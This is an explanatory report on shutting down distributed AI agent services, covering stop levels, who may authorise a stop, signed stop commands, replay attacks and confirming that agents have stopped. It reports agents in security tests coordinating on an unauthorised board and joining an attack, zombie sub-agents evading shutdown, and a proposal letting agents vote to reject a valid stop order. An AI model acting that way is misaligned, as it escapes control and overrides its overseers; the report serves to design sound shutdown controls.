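# Terminating a distributed AI service: who may give the order, and how a signed command reaches every agent

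## What does it mean to terminate a distributed AI service?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model picks each action, such as sending an email, paying an invoice or starting another program, and ordinary software carries it out. A distributed AI service consists of many agents that run on many machines and share one job. Terminating the service means shutting down every agent, which goes further than pausing them or restricting what they may do. The term "AI kill switch" usually covers all three. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products, according to Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*.

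The image of a switch comes from machinery. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, told Hall that a factory has one big switch for all its machines, but that the AI equivalent is more an aspiration than a reality. In the same article, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation thinks a local cutoff is probably trivial, since "you literally unplug a cable". The two views are compatible. Unplugging works if everything that has to stop depends on that cable, and it causes little disruption if nothing else does. But powerful AI systems run across several computers, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* concludes that there is no single plug to pull.

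### One service, 253 agents

The language model inside an agent only turns input into output. Software called the harness converts that output into actions and feeds the results back to the model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes the resulting loop as planning, acting, observing the outcome and repeating. Many copies of the same model and harness can run at once, and each running copy, with its own context, counts as a separate agent.

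Some systems can "spawn" sub-agents for particular sub-tasks, according to guidance on agents by the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts. An agent that starts and directs others is a coordinator.

The running example is an invented parcel company. One agent at the top starts 12 regional agents and divides each day's deliveries among them. Each regional agent starts and directs 20 workers, so there are 240 workers and 253 agents in all. The regional agents are coordinators too, but "the coordinator" always means the agent at the top. The workers email customers, rebook failed deliveries and pay depot fees. For parcels from abroad, they also exchange messages with an agent that belongs to a separate firm, a customs broker, and runs on the broker's machines.

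Few companies run anything like this yet. In their consultations, Reid and colleagues found that firms in mid-2026 rarely connected agents to each other by design. The main exception was coding tools that start worker agents. Larger groups exist in research settings. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes one from July 2026. Roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately during security tests exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

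If an operator at the parcel company closes the coordinator, the other 252 agents can keep running, because they are separate programs with their own tasks and their own access to email and payments. Reid and colleagues list this among the standard failures of such systems, in which sub-agents keep running unseen after someone terminates the agent supervising them. If their credentials still work, these sub-agents are zombie agents. Reid and colleagues suggest recursive shutdown as one remedy, in which a coordinator passes the stop signal down to everything it started. This helps when the coordinator is working, but a coordinator that has crashed, or whose misbehaviour is the reason for the stop, may not pass the signal on.

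An agent may also have scheduled a future task or launched an ordinary program that continues without it. Lu (2026) makes this point about test environments in *Safe AI Evaluation*, and it applies to deployed services too. Stopping an agent can even trigger a task. Lu's example is a program that starts a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. An operator has to disable that task before stopping the agent.

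A stop is more dependable when a component outside the model, called an enforcement point, carries it out. A message asking the model to stop achieves little if the harness goes on executing tool calls. The enforcement point can be a process supervisor, the software that starts and closes programs on a machine, or a gateway, a checkpoint that an agent's requests must pass on their way to other services. *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026) defines the enforcement point as the component that can apply or refuse a control instruction at the place where it matters. The paper is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that its author submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and that no standards body has adopted.

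The company can close its own 253 agents and refuse further messages from the customs broker's agent, but it cannot close that agent because it has no enforcement point on the broker's machines. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent-monitoring firm Evoke Security, similarly advises companies to manage the agents they control and keep outside agents out of their systems.

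### Five ways of stopping, and what each leaves running

*The Covenant* (Howlett, 2026), a proposed protocol for governing AI agents, defines the clearest published set of stop levels: suspend, terminate and halt. It too is unadopted, and the IETF's tracker lists it as an individual draft with no consensus, but its levels are a useful starting point.

**Pausing** leaves the most in place. A suspended agent makes no outgoing calls, but it keeps its memory and unfinished tasks, and new requests to it wait in a queue. An agent paused while rebooking forty parcel deliveries will continue when someone resumes it, even if it was rebooking some of them wrongly.

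**Terminating** ends the session. In Howlett's scheme, the system reverses queued transactions or marks them as interrupted, and voids payments that have not settled. But termination may not undo what other systems have already accepted. *AI's kill switch*, an opinion piece in Gulf News, gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, and the business has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still stoppable. Similarly, the parcel company's customers keep the emails they have received, and the broker's agent may go on processing the customs forms it already has.

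**Halting** stops an agent immediately, without any clean-up, so a worker might be stopped after booking a van but before telling the customer. A halt does not rely on the agent's software to clean up properly, which is presumably why Howlett reserves it for urgent safety events. A halt also blocks new agents within its scope (the agents the command covers) until someone signs an order to resume.

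Under Howlett's rules, only the authority that ordered a suspension or halt, or a higher one, can allow the agents to resume, but after a termination the operator may restart them without such permission, subject to whatever constraints still apply. So a regulator who wanted the parcel company's agents to stay down would do better to suspend or halt them than to terminate them, despite what the names of the levels suggest.

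**Revoking credentials** invalidates the secret keys or tokens that agents use to prove their identity, so other services refuse them, but the agents' program keeps running. Howlett acknowledges that a revoked agent may go on operating in its "silo" with whatever local resources it has, cut off from the services and payments that honour the revocation. A parcel worker without credentials could no longer pay a depot fee, but it could keep planning routes and writing files to its own disk. Revocation also depends on other services checking credentials often enough. ASD's ACSC warns about systems that evaluate permissions only at start-up and then rely on an outdated "allow".

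**Deleting the model** may not stop anything immediately. A model is a large file of numbers, and a copy already loaded into a machine's memory can keep running after someone erases the file from disk. Scheduled jobs that don't use the model are unaffected. A firm that rents its model from a supplier has no file to delete. Shutting down a firm's own service doesn't stop copies of the same model elsewhere, a distinction that Gulf News also draws.

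Because each method leaves something behind, shutdowns in practice combine several. CrowdStrike, a US security company, sells a switch that terminates an agent, prevents it from launching again and cuts its access to the company network, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. The procedure that Lu proposes also covers delegated work. It cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules, revokes access, and removes saved instructions that could restart the work. For the parcel company, ending the service would mean doing roughly all of this for 253 agents and anything they had launched.

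### Six roles behind the off switch

The question "who controls the off switch?" runs together at least six jobs, which different people or machines can hold.

| Role | What the holder does | In the parcel company |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Notices that something is wrong | A monitoring program flags workers that pay the same depot fee again and again |
| Triggering | Starts the stop procedure | The engineer on duty requests a stop for all 253 agents |
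| Authorising | Makes the command valid | The operations director signs it |
| Executing | Carries out the stop | Process supervisors close the agents, and the payment gateway refuses their requests |
| Vetoing | Blocks or cancels the stop | The finance director shows that the fees were genuine and calls it off |
| Authorising a restart | Allows the agents to run again | The operations director signs a second order after an inquiry |

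Organisations split these jobs in ways that a phrase like "human control" can hide. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI changed its response procedure. According to Axios, an AI monitor reads the reasoning text that agents produce and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. The responders must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. On that description, an AI system detects the problem and starts the procedure, while people execute the pause. The authorisation lies mostly in a standing rule that people wrote in advance, and the responders have something closer to a time-limited veto. OpenAI says it is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove people from the execution as well.

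Detection belongs in the list because a stop is useless without it. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga, objecting to CrowdStrike's product in Cybernews, said that stopping an agent is easier than knowing in time which one to stop and proving afterwards what it did. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to settle before deployment who owns an agentic system, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. The reported advice doesn't cover who can veto a stop or restart the agents. Both need settling, because anyone who can restart the parcel company's agents five minutes after a stop can, in effect, veto it.

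A human-only rule could apply to any of the six roles. In its basic form it bars AI systems from authorising a termination command, and wider variants also bar them from triggering or vetoing one. The practical burden varies greatly by role. If only humans could detect problems, people would have to read the activity of 253 agents as it happened. If only humans could execute the stop, someone would have to close 253 programs by hand. A human-only rule for authorisation requires just one decision, though termination has to wait for it. Whether the rule is wise is a separate, contested question, and arguing about it is unproductive until both sides say which role they mean.

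### What a digital signature proves

Anyone who can send an agent a message can tell it to stop. The parcel company's workers read email from customers, so a rival or a prankster could email them a stop order. An enforcement point therefore needs a way to distinguish the company's order from a fake.

A digital signature provides one. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, which are in essence very large numbers. She keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who may need to check her orders. To sign an order, her software runs a calculation on the private key and the exact message, and the result is the signature, which travels along with the message. The receiver runs a second calculation on the message, the signature and the public key, and gets a yes or a no:

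signature = Sign(private key, message)

Verify(public key, message, signature) = yes or no

With a sound algorithm, nobody knows a practical way to produce a signature that passes this check without the private key. If someone intercepts an order to stop region 7 and changes it to "all regions", the old signature fails the check.

If the company had used one shared password instead of two keys, every machine that checked the password would also be able to give the order, and an intruder on one worker's machine could shut down the other 252 agents. A public key can safely be stored on every machine because it can only be used to check orders.

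A successful signature check shows that the private key was used on exactly this message. It does not show who used the key, whether that person had the right to stop these particular agents, or whether stopping them was a good idea. An order signed in March will still pass in October unless the message carries a date or serial number and the receiver checks it. According to Abak, a signature establishes only what the signed content and the verified link between the key and its owner support, and it does not make the signer's statements true.

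The same limit affects any attempt to reserve the command for people. Howlett bars all AI processes from the part of his system that issues stop commands, but he specifies that the barrier checks the class of credential, not whether a human is using it. If one of the parcel company's agents obtained the operations director's private key, its order would pass the check as hers would.

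## How does a signed command stop the agents that receive it?

A signature lets a receiver tell the company's order from a fake, but the order still has to reach the right machines and change what runs on them. Suppose the parcel company's workers keep paying the same depot fee, and the operations director decides to terminate all 253 agents. The agents run on 23 machines, 11 to a machine, and each machine has its own process supervisor. A payment gateway stands between the agents and the bank. The order then has 24 receivers, the 23 supervisors and the gateway, and none of them is an AI model.

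The Covenant, Howlett's unadopted draft of June 2026, is a good specimen because it includes complete examples of stop commands.

### Writing and signing the order

The stop command in Howlett's draft has seven fields. The table shows his example for terminating one agent at an invented firm, Acme AI.

| Field | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| level | 1 | Sets the effect: 0 suspends, 1 terminates, 2 halts |
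| scope | /org/acme_ai/instance/agent-session-01 | Identifies the agents to stop, here only one |
| reason | policy violation detected | Explains the order for the record |
| issued_by | /org/acme_ai | Names the issuer |
| timestamp | 30 May 2026, 21:00 UTC | Dates the order |
| expires | null (empty) | Unclear, see below |
| signature | a placeholder | Ties the order to the issuer's key |

Level and scope are independent, so an organisation can use the same seven fields to suspend one agent or halt its whole fleet. The parcel company's order would have level 1 and the scope /org/parcel.

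The draft doesn't define "expires". In its example of a suspension, the field holds a time an hour and 45 minutes after the order. This may mean that receivers should ignore the order if it arrives later than that, or that the suspension ends then, in which case the agents go back to work without the resume command that Howlett requires elsewhere. An order needs two fields, one for the latest time a receiver may accept it and one for how long the stop lasts.

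The signer must also specify the order's exact bytes. Two programs can write the same seven fields in a different sequence or with different spacing, and a signature calculated on one version will fail on the other, so a genuine stop would look like a forgery. Abak, whose draft is also unadopted, requires records of an order to refer either to the exact instruction or to a standard form that everyone derives by the same declared rule. The simplest practice is to sign the bytes, send those same bytes, and check them before any program reformats them. Howlett gives no rule for specifying the bytes. He also puts the signature inside the object it signs, so the signer must omit or blank the signature field before calculating the signature, and a receiver has to guess which.

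Next comes the choice of key. Howlett arranges the main keys in a chain:

- **The root authority key** lasts five to ten years. Its holder keeps it offline and needs several parties' authorisation to use it.
- **Sub-authority keys** belong to agencies and organisations and last one to three years. The root key certifies them, meaning that it signs a statement of whose they are.
- **Leash keys** belong to the people or systems that handle each agent. The organisation's sub-authority key certifies them, and the agent cannot see them.
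- **Session keys** last minutes to hours. The agent holds its own and uses it to identify itself to other services.

A receiver that trusts the root public key can follow this chain down to any other key. The operations director would sign with the company's sub-authority key, as the issuer does in the example above.

The suspension example doesn't fit this arrangement. It covers all the agents of a user called Smith, but its signature is labeled as a session key's, the only kind of key an AI process holds. If receivers accepted such orders, one of Smith's agents could suspend all the others. It might also be able to lift a suspension that Smith had ordered, because a resume needs only the same authority as the stop. Howlett otherwise bars AI processes from issuing stops, so the label may just be a mistake, but an implementer who copied the example would introduce this vulnerability.

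### Three ways to distribute it

With **direct push**, the company's control program contacts each of the 24 receivers and waits for a reply. Howlett's stop procedure works roughly this way, sending the order to whoever holds the agent's leash key. Ona's *stop agent execution* documents a commercial example, a command on a platform that runs coding agents. Each request stops one running agent, so the parcel company would need to send 253 requests. The sender authenticates with a bearer token, a secret string that works for anyone who has it, and the reply has no fields for reporting what happened to the agent.

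Push is quick, and the sender can see which machines failed to reply. But push depends on an accurate list of receivers. If someone adds a twenty-fourth machine and forgets to list it, its agents will keep running.

With a **message channel**, the supervisors subscribe to a message server and the company publishes the order once. In an example from *Termination using Intervention Handler*, Microsoft's guide to its AutoGen agent software, a handler outside the agents watches for a termination message. When one appears, the program stops the runtime, the software in which the agents run. The handler checks the message's type but not its sender or any signature, so any component able to publish could stop the whole group. That is tolerable in a demonstration, but at the parcel company, where workers read email from strangers, a hijacked worker could shut down the service this way.

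A **ledger** is a shared record, with copies on many computers, to which participants can only add. The company would add its signed stop, and each supervisor would read the ledger every few seconds. A machine that was offline at the time would find the order when it came back. (The Covenant also has something called a ledger, but by default it is an ordinary database for keeping records, and stop orders don't travel through it.)

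The closest deployed case is Akash, a marketplace for rented computing. According to Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, the owner of a deployment submits a "close" transaction to stop its containers, which are packaged programs on the provider's machines. The containers also stop when the owner's prepaid balance reaches zero. Akash isn't specific to AI, but an agent in one of these containers would stop too. Providers can also close a lease, and Akash Network's *Resource Reclamation* warns that an immediate closure ends the customer's programs without notice and may lose data.

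Akash Network's *Akash Provider FAQ and Guide*, in a copy hosted outside the network's own site, gives the time between blocks (batches of new ledger entries) as about 6.1 seconds. Two programs that send transactions from the same account within that time can cause an error, so an operator who relied on this method would be wise to reserve an account for emergency stops.

Olas is closer to the subject because it registers AI agent services on public ledgers. Olas' *life cycle of a service* describes how an owner moves a service from one state to another by approving transactions, and Olas' *autonomy service* lets the owner sign them with a key file or a hardware wallet. But these transactions change a registry entry, and a running agent stops only if software on its machine reads that entry and acts on it. Ledger transactions do stop rented programs today, but neither system is an emergency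 stop for a fleet of AI agents.

| Method | Delay | Main point of failure | What an attacker gains by blocking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct push | One network trip per receiver, plus retries | The sending program and its list of receivers | The cut-off machines keep running, but the sender sees that they haven't replied |
| Message channel | One trip to the message server and one onward | The message server | All subscribers miss the order, and the company may see only that it published successfully |
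| Ledger | The wait for the next block plus the gap between readings | The connection through which each supervisor reads the ledger | Supervisors go by an old copy until they reach a current one |

The company could both push the order to all 24 receivers and post it where supervisors check regularly. An attacker would then have to block both routes to stop it. The signature travels with the order, so a relay can delay or drop the order but cannot change it unnoticed.

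An attacker who blocks a stop command gains as much time as the agents are allowed to run without contact. *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026), another unadopted individual draft, which expires on 30 July 2026, sets these limits by risk tier. High-risk agents get five minutes before they must restrict themselves to a few safe operations, and medium-risk ones, such as trading bots, get an hour on stored approvals. Low-risk agents, such as coding assistants, may work offline indefinitely, so an attacker who cuts one off gains unlimited time. The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a regular message without which an agent's permission to run lapses.

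Waiting for agents to check in is slow even without an attacker. In Aylward's illustrative table, coding assistants check in hourly and simple chatbots daily. If the stop command were sent only in replies to these check-ins, a coding assistant could run for up to an hour after the order.

### What each receiver checks

Each receiver then decides whether to act. The checks fit in a few lines:

```
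on receiving (order_bytes, signature):
    order = parse(order_bytes)
    key   = certified_key(order.issued_by)

    if Verify(key, order_bytes, signature) = no:   reject
    if not governs(order.issued_by, order.scope):  reject
    if order.id is in seen_orders:                 return earlier result
    if now > order.accept_until:                   reject

    save order.id and the stop to disk
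    carry out the stop
```

Howlett's command lacks two of these fields, "id" and "accept_until". The second line of checks, on authority, also causes problems in his draft, although it looks simple.

Under his rule, an issuer may stop only what it governs. Governments, companies, users and agents sit in a hierarchy that works like folders on a computer, and an issuer's authority covers its own folder and everything inside it. The parcel company governs its own agents, so the director's order passes this check.

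In Howlett's example of a halt, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) halts all of Acme AI pending an investigation, but a receiver that applied the scope rule would refuse the order. In the draft's sample hierarchy, Acme sits inside New Jersey, which sits inside the federal government. The FTC has a separate folder under the federal government, and Acme isn't in it. Acme's own rules also leave the FTC off the list of who may order an emergency stop, which names Acme, New Jersey and the federal government. The federal government could sign the halt itself, or the FTC could head a second hierarchy, which the draft permits, but the example does neither.

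The names make the check harder still, because a path can omit the authorities above it. Acme's path, /org/acme_ai, omits the governments above Acme. In the sample hierarchy, Smith's agents sit under Smith, but the paths in their identifiers omit Smith. A receiver therefore needs a trusted map of who sits under whom. If it only compared text, it could get an order to suspend Smith's agents and find none. Text comparison can also match too many agents. At the parcel company, matching every path that begins with "/org/parcel/region-1" would also stop the agents in regions 10, 11 and 12.

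Aylward also requires signatures from several regional authorities for a fleet-wide shutdown, and in the highest risk tiers the agents themselves may vote. If more than 75 per cent of them reject a validly signed order as anomalous, the fleet ignores it, restricts its own operations and alerts a human board. The vote protects against a hijacked authority ordering, say, a hospital's agents to shut down, but it also lets the agents block a genuine order.

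### Replaying an old stop

Suppose the parcel company suspends its agents one evening in May and resumes them the next morning. In June, an intruder who kept a copy of the suspension order sends it again. The signature is still valid and the company still governs its agents. If the order follows the pattern of Howlett's terminate and halt examples, its "expires" field is empty. The order also has no identifier that would let a receiver recognise it as old. Nothing in the format prevents the agents from stopping a second time, and the copy may keep working until the company's key expires, up to three years after the key was issued.

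An intruder could replay a stop command under the draft as written, but would first have to break into a component that has a control connection, because Howlett requires both ends of every such connection to authenticate themselves. He also requires a ledger entry for each stop, and a receiver could search the ledger for duplicates, although he doesn't require it to. The timestamp is a poor substitute for an identifier because the examples give times only to the minute, so two genuine orders in the same minute could be identical. A receiver could also refuse any stop older than the latest resume, but the draft has no format for a resume command, so the receiver has no agreed date to compare.

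Giving each command an identifier solves most of the problem of repeated delivery. Abak requires an identifier that stays the same from the issuer to the final record, plus a way to tell repeated delivery attempts apart. The company can then send the command five times over a bad connection, and a receiver that has already acted on it returns its earlier result.

Each order also needs a deadline after which receivers reject it, and the company has to choose its length carefully. If receivers must accept an order within five minutes, a machine that was offline for ten will reject a genuine stop order. With a longer deadline, receivers have to remember old identifiers for longer. One solution is to keep the deadline short and have the control program send a newly signed order, with a new identifier, to any machine that hasn't confirmed. This is safe even if the machine's agent has already stopped,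 because stopping it again does no harm.

Replaying an old resume command is more dangerous than replaying an old stop command. If the company shuts down its agents in October because they are misusing payments, a copied resume command from May could restart them. A resume command should therefore contain the identifier of the stop it lifts, so that the May command cannot lift the October stop. Aylward requires a restart token from the authority before an agent can run again, and that token would also need to contain the stop's identifier.

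### From an accepted order to a stopped process

The supervisor saves the stop to disk before it does anything else. It normally restarts programs that crash, so if it closed an agent without recording why, it might start that agent again seconds later or after the machine reboots. The supervisor checks the disk for current stops before starting any agent.

It also has to refuse new agents in the scope. The 12 regional agents start workers, so if the supervisors close the workers first, the regional agents may replace them. In Howlett's scheme, only a halt explicitly blocks new agents. A company that also wants the clean-up of a termination could try suspending the whole scope and then terminating it.

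The payment gateway can act at the same time as the supervisors. It refuses further payments from all 253 agents, including any whose supervisor has failed. In Howlett's similar arrangement, agents never hold outside credentials. A protected component called the vault keeps the credentials and makes calls on the agents' behalf. When a stop arrives, the leash-key holder suspends the agent's session key, and the vault blocks the agent's pending payments.

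His termination procedure then deals with unfinished transactions, records the stop and notifies the owner, but no step closes the program. Anyone who followed the procedure literally would leave the agent running without access to anything, even though the definition of "terminate" includes ending the session.

Cutting all access at once can also get in the way of clean-up. A worker that has cancelled one van and not yet booked another may need a few more seconds. Larsson (2026), in *Agent Identity, Trust and Lifecycle Protocol (AITLP)*, goes a long way to accommodate this. Under this individual draft, also unadopted and with an expiry date of 5 October 2026, a terminated agent:

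1. accepts no new tasks
2. finishes its current ones, within five minutes
3. writes down what it has learned for a successor
4. encrypts and stores that document
5. notifies the person or agent responsible for it
6. ceases operation and revokes its own certificate

That is reasonable for retiring an agent that works well. If workers are paying the wrong fees, though, it could let them continue for five more minutes, and it relies on the suspect program to shut itself down.

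A compromise would suit the parcel company better. The gateway blocks new payments immediately but allows cancellations for, say, 30 seconds. Meanwhile, each supervisor sends its 11 agents a request to exit. After that time, each supervisor has the operating system force any agents still running to close, along with any ordinary programs they launched, and the gateway cuts off their remaining access.

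Fees that went through before the stop remain paid, because a control is not retroactive, as Abak puts it.

In this set-up, the order's scope covers the coordinator, the regional agents and the workers, and each supervisor receives the order directly, so no agent needs to relay it to another. If some sub-agents are reachable only through another agent, that agent should forward the original signed bytes. The sub-agents can then check the company's signature themselves instead of trusting the agent in between, although that agent could still fail to forward the order.

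Finally, each receiver replies with the order's identifier and what it did, such as "11 agents closed". Abak forbids a receiver to acknowledge an order before reading and matching it. Determining whether these replies prove that the agents have stopped is a separate, difficult problem.

All of this needs rehearsal, but Howlett's draft is inconsistent about whether halts must be tested. Its list of mandatory requirements includes implementing and testing suspension and termination but omits halts, which he reserves for urgent safety events. The audit checklist, however, includes whether a halt is "operable and tested". On the application form for a compliance certificate, only applicants to the highest tier are asked for a recent halt test. An auditor could therefore pass or fail the same system depending on which page she used. I expect halts to need testing most, because operators probably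 use them least and they leave the most work unfinished.

### Why the company cannot terminate the broker's agent

The customs broker's agent sits in the broker's own folder, /org/broker, outside /org/parcel. Only the broker, or an authority above it, can order that agent to stop. If the parcel company sent it a signed stop, the broker's supervisor would confirm that the signature was valid but reject the command because the parcel company has no authority over that folder, even if both firms used the same protocol. Otherwise any company could shut down its competitors' agents.

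The parcel company can refuse service instead. It cancels the access key it gave the broker's agent, its gateway drops the agent's connection, and its systems stop reading the agent's messages. The agent keeps running and can still work for the broker's other customers.

Howlett proposes revocable badges to isolate an agent more widely. Every agent carries a signed identity badge from its own organisation, and participating services check it against a public registry before they accept a connection. To revoke a badge, an authority signs a short notice with the key, reason, issuer and time, and posts it to the registry. Services that see the notice drop the agent's connection and refuse its requests, and the vault freezes its payment tokens. The agent can return only after a review, with a new badge.

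The parcel company can't do this by itself either. It didn't issue the broker's badge, so it would have to persuade the broker, or an authority above the broker, to revoke it. Even then, the revocation would affect only services that check badges. Howlett argues that universal adoption is unnecessary if most of the market's gateways and payment processors take part, but the agent could still deal with those that don't.

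Revocation also takes time to spread. Howlett describes the checks as real-time but lets services reuse an earlier result for as long as the registry's operator allows, so a revoked badge may still pass during that time. Aylward's equivalent, a signed quarantine list, comes out every 15 minutes. Larsson requires notice within seconds and forbids relying only on periodic checks, but allows agents with unreliable connections a grace period of up to five minutes.

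An attacker who wanted to keep a revoked agent working would try to cut services off from the registry. Howlett doesn't specify what a service should do when it can't reach the registry. If the service accepts the badge anyway, the revoked agent can keep using it, but if it refuses, the attacker can shut out every honest agent that uses the service.

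## How can an operator know that every connected agent has stopped?

If the control program reports the operations director's order as "sent", that shows only that the order left the program. The workers may still be paying depot fees. Abak's unadopted draft separates the stages that words like "sent" and "stopped" blur together. The table applies the main stages to the parcel company.

| Stage | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
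|---|---|---|
| Decision | The director's signed order | Nobody has sent it |
| Dispatch | A log entry made as the order leaves the control program | The network loses the order |
| Receipt | A supervisor's reply with the order's identifier | The supervisor refuses the order, or crashes before acting on it |
| Enforcement | The supervisor's report that it closed the agent | The report is wrong, or another copy of the agent is running elsewhere |
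| Observed effect | An outside record that the agent's activity ceased | The agent is active where nobody is looking |

Evidence that a stop order has completed one stage doesn't show that it has completed the next. If a message server answers "queued", the order has reached that server but may have gone no further. A supervisor's acknowledgement is ambiguous because the supervisor might send it after reading the order, after saving it to disk, or after closing the agents. Abak forbids using one acknowledgement for several of these steps unless the protocol defines what the combined acknowledgement means.

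To confirm that every agent has stopped, the company needs an observer who neither sent the order nor carried it out, because a faulty or hijacked supervisor could report "agent closed" while the agent kept running. In his own trial, Abak kept enforcement reports in a log that the controlled system could alter, so he called them corroboration rather than proof.

The parcel company could ask its bank. If the bank received no payments from the workers between 14:05 and 14:30, that shows only that no payments got through. The workers might still have been sending emails, or trying to pay while the gateway blocked every attempt. The gateway's log of refused requests is more useful. If it contains a request from worker 88 at 14:12, then either worker 88 is still running or someone else has its credentials.

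### Accounting for 253 commands

So far, one order has gone to 24 receivers: the 23 supervisors and the gateway. The first version of Abak's draft, from August 2026, counted orders, so one supervisor's reply could have marked the whole order as confirmed. The second version, from 4 September, counts a separate delivery for each receiver that must get the order. The director's order therefore creates 24 deliveries, and each machine's reply confirms only its own.

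Even with 24 replies, the operator would see totals such as "11 agents closed" rather than the status of each agent. Suppose the company instead issues a separate command for each agent, addressed to the supervisor of the machine running that agent. Excluding the gateway, that makes 253 commands with one receiver each. Nearly everything works on 22 of the machines, but the twenty-third has a bad connection.

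| Result | Commands | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 241 | The right supervisor replied with the right identifier and content |
| Explicit failure | 3 | The network returned an error for three commands to the twenty-third machine |
| Unconfirmed | 8 | The network accepted the other eight, and no reply came back |
| Invalid | 1 | The control program wrote one command without its identifier, so nobody can match a reply to it |

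Abak has three more classes, all empty here. They cover a receiver whose copy differs from the command sent, records that contradict each other, and cases that the evidence can't settle for some other reason. His accounting rule is that every expected delivery falls into exactly one class and that the classes add up to the number expected:

253 = 241 + 3 + 8 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0

The rule matters because a program that counted only replies and error messages would report on 244 commands and leave out the eight that got neither.

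The company can now claim 241 confirmed deliveries, but not that 95 per cent of its agents have stopped, because Abak uses "confirmed" only for receipt. It needs a second tally of what the supervisors did. They might report closing 236 of the 241 agents, finding three that had already crashed and being unable to determine the state of two. Abak would class these outcomes as applied, no effect and unknown, and he has a fourth class for a supervisor that refuses.

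Managers will probably want a single verdict. Here it can be "fail", because three deliveries are known to have failed. If the company successfully re-sent those three and the invalid command, only the eight unanswered deliveries would remain, and the verdict would become "inconclusive". Abak doesn't allow a "fail" based only on missing evidence, or a "pass" while any expected delivery is unconfirmed.

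### What silence means

The twenty-third machine might have lost power, in which case its agents have stopped. It might have received all eight commands and closed those agents, then lost its connection before it could reply. Or a split in the network, called a network partition, might have cut the machine off from the control program but not from customers' mail servers. The company's control program can't distinguish these cases because it receives no reply in any of them.

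The company can record that no reply had arrived by 14:05, but this doesn't show what happened on the machine. If the replies arrive at 14:20, a new report can list the eight commands as confirmed. Abak recommends keeping the earlier report as well, presumably because investigators may want to know what the company knew at 14:05.

Abak forbids treating a safety-relevant command as delivered without confirmation, but he lets the operator decide what to do if none arrives. The operator might retry, alert a person or fall back on some fail-safe measure. If the company automatically cuts the power to every machine that fails to reply, anyone who can block replies can make it shut down healthy machines.

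### "Every agent" needs a list

All of these sums start from the company's list of 253 agents. Abak requires the operator to fix the list of expected deliveries before using the replies. If the company built its list from the replies, the list would show 241 agents, all confirmed, and omit the other 12. The list also needs a closing time, since regional agents can start new workers while the director is signing. It is safer to block new agents before taking the inventory.

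A closed list can still be incomplete, for example if someone at a depot started an extra worker on a spare laptop and told nobody. Abak therefore separates lists the operator has verified as complete from lists someone has merely declared complete. With a declared list, the company can make claims about "all 253 listed agents", but a claim about "every agent" requires evidence that there are no others, which he leaves the operator to find.

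Records from outside the agent team would help, such as the cloud provider's invoice or the model supplier's bill. If each agent has its own access key and the supplier bills for 254 keys, but the company's list has fewer agents, the list is missing at least one. Unexpected replies are the company's best clue that its list is wrong. Suppose the company also publishes its order on a message channel, and a supervisor on an unlisted machine picks it up and answers. The answer matches no expected delivery, so Abak classes it as an "orphan" and requires the company to count it.

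An order can also match no agents. If the director mistypes the scope as region 13 in a company with 12 regions, the order will have no receivers, and therefore no failures or missing replies, so it could easily be mistaken for a success. Abak's second version requires the report to include such an order, stating that it had zero deliveries and why.

These rules have had little practical testing. Abak describes partial trials of his own and is still looking for independent implementations.

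### Stop commands to thousands of infected computers

Two US operations against botnets provide field evidence on a larger scale. A botnet is a network of infected computers that take commands from a server, usually run by a criminal. Whoever seizes the server can also send commands, including one to stop.

Coreflood was a botnet that stole personal and financial information. On 12 April 2011, US authorities seized five of its control servers and, with a court's permission, set up two substitutes. The *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) explains that infected computers regularly contacted the control servers for instructions, and that the substitutes sent those in the United States an instruction to stop running Coreflood.

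Coreflood tried to run again whenever an infected computer restarted, and the substitute server had to stop it each time. The authorities could have removed the program but chose not to. Barry Greene, whose organisation ran the replacement servers, told Krebs on Security that officials "didn't want to do the uninstall, just exit". The government later planned to uninstall Coreflood for victims it could identify, if they consented in writing.

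Officials measured their progress by counting "beacons", the messages that infected computers sent to the server. Beacons from American computers fell from about 800,000 on 13 April to fewer than 100,000 on 22 April, according to eWeek's *Microsoft, FBI Reprogram Botnet to Remove Coreflood Permanently*. The government estimated that the botnet had shrunk by nearly 90 per cent, but it acknowledged that the number of beacons was not the number of infected computers. A computer sends several beacons if it restarts several times in a day and none if it stays off. The number of infected computers was unknown because the government was not collecting the data that would have identified each one.

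The court order covered only the United States, so infected computers abroad received no stop command. Their beacons still fell by more than 75 per cent in the same period, so it is doubtful that the stop command caused most of the American decline. The government credited two other causes. Antivirus companies had caught up because Coreflood could no longer update itself, and victims who learned of the infection may have disconnected or cleaned their computers. The government didn't know for certain why the decline was steeper in the United States.

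The stop command gave victims time to make repairs. One hospital network that found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers could investigate and repair the damage without also having to fight ongoing data loss.

The operation against PlugX, spying software that the FBI attributes to Chinese state-sponsored hackers, used a more thorough command. French police had gained access to the control server, and PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. According to the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, from December 2024, this command stopped the program, deleted its files and removed the Windows settings that launched it at start-up. Restarting the computer should therefore not have brought it back, but an infected USB stick could have, since this variant spread that way.

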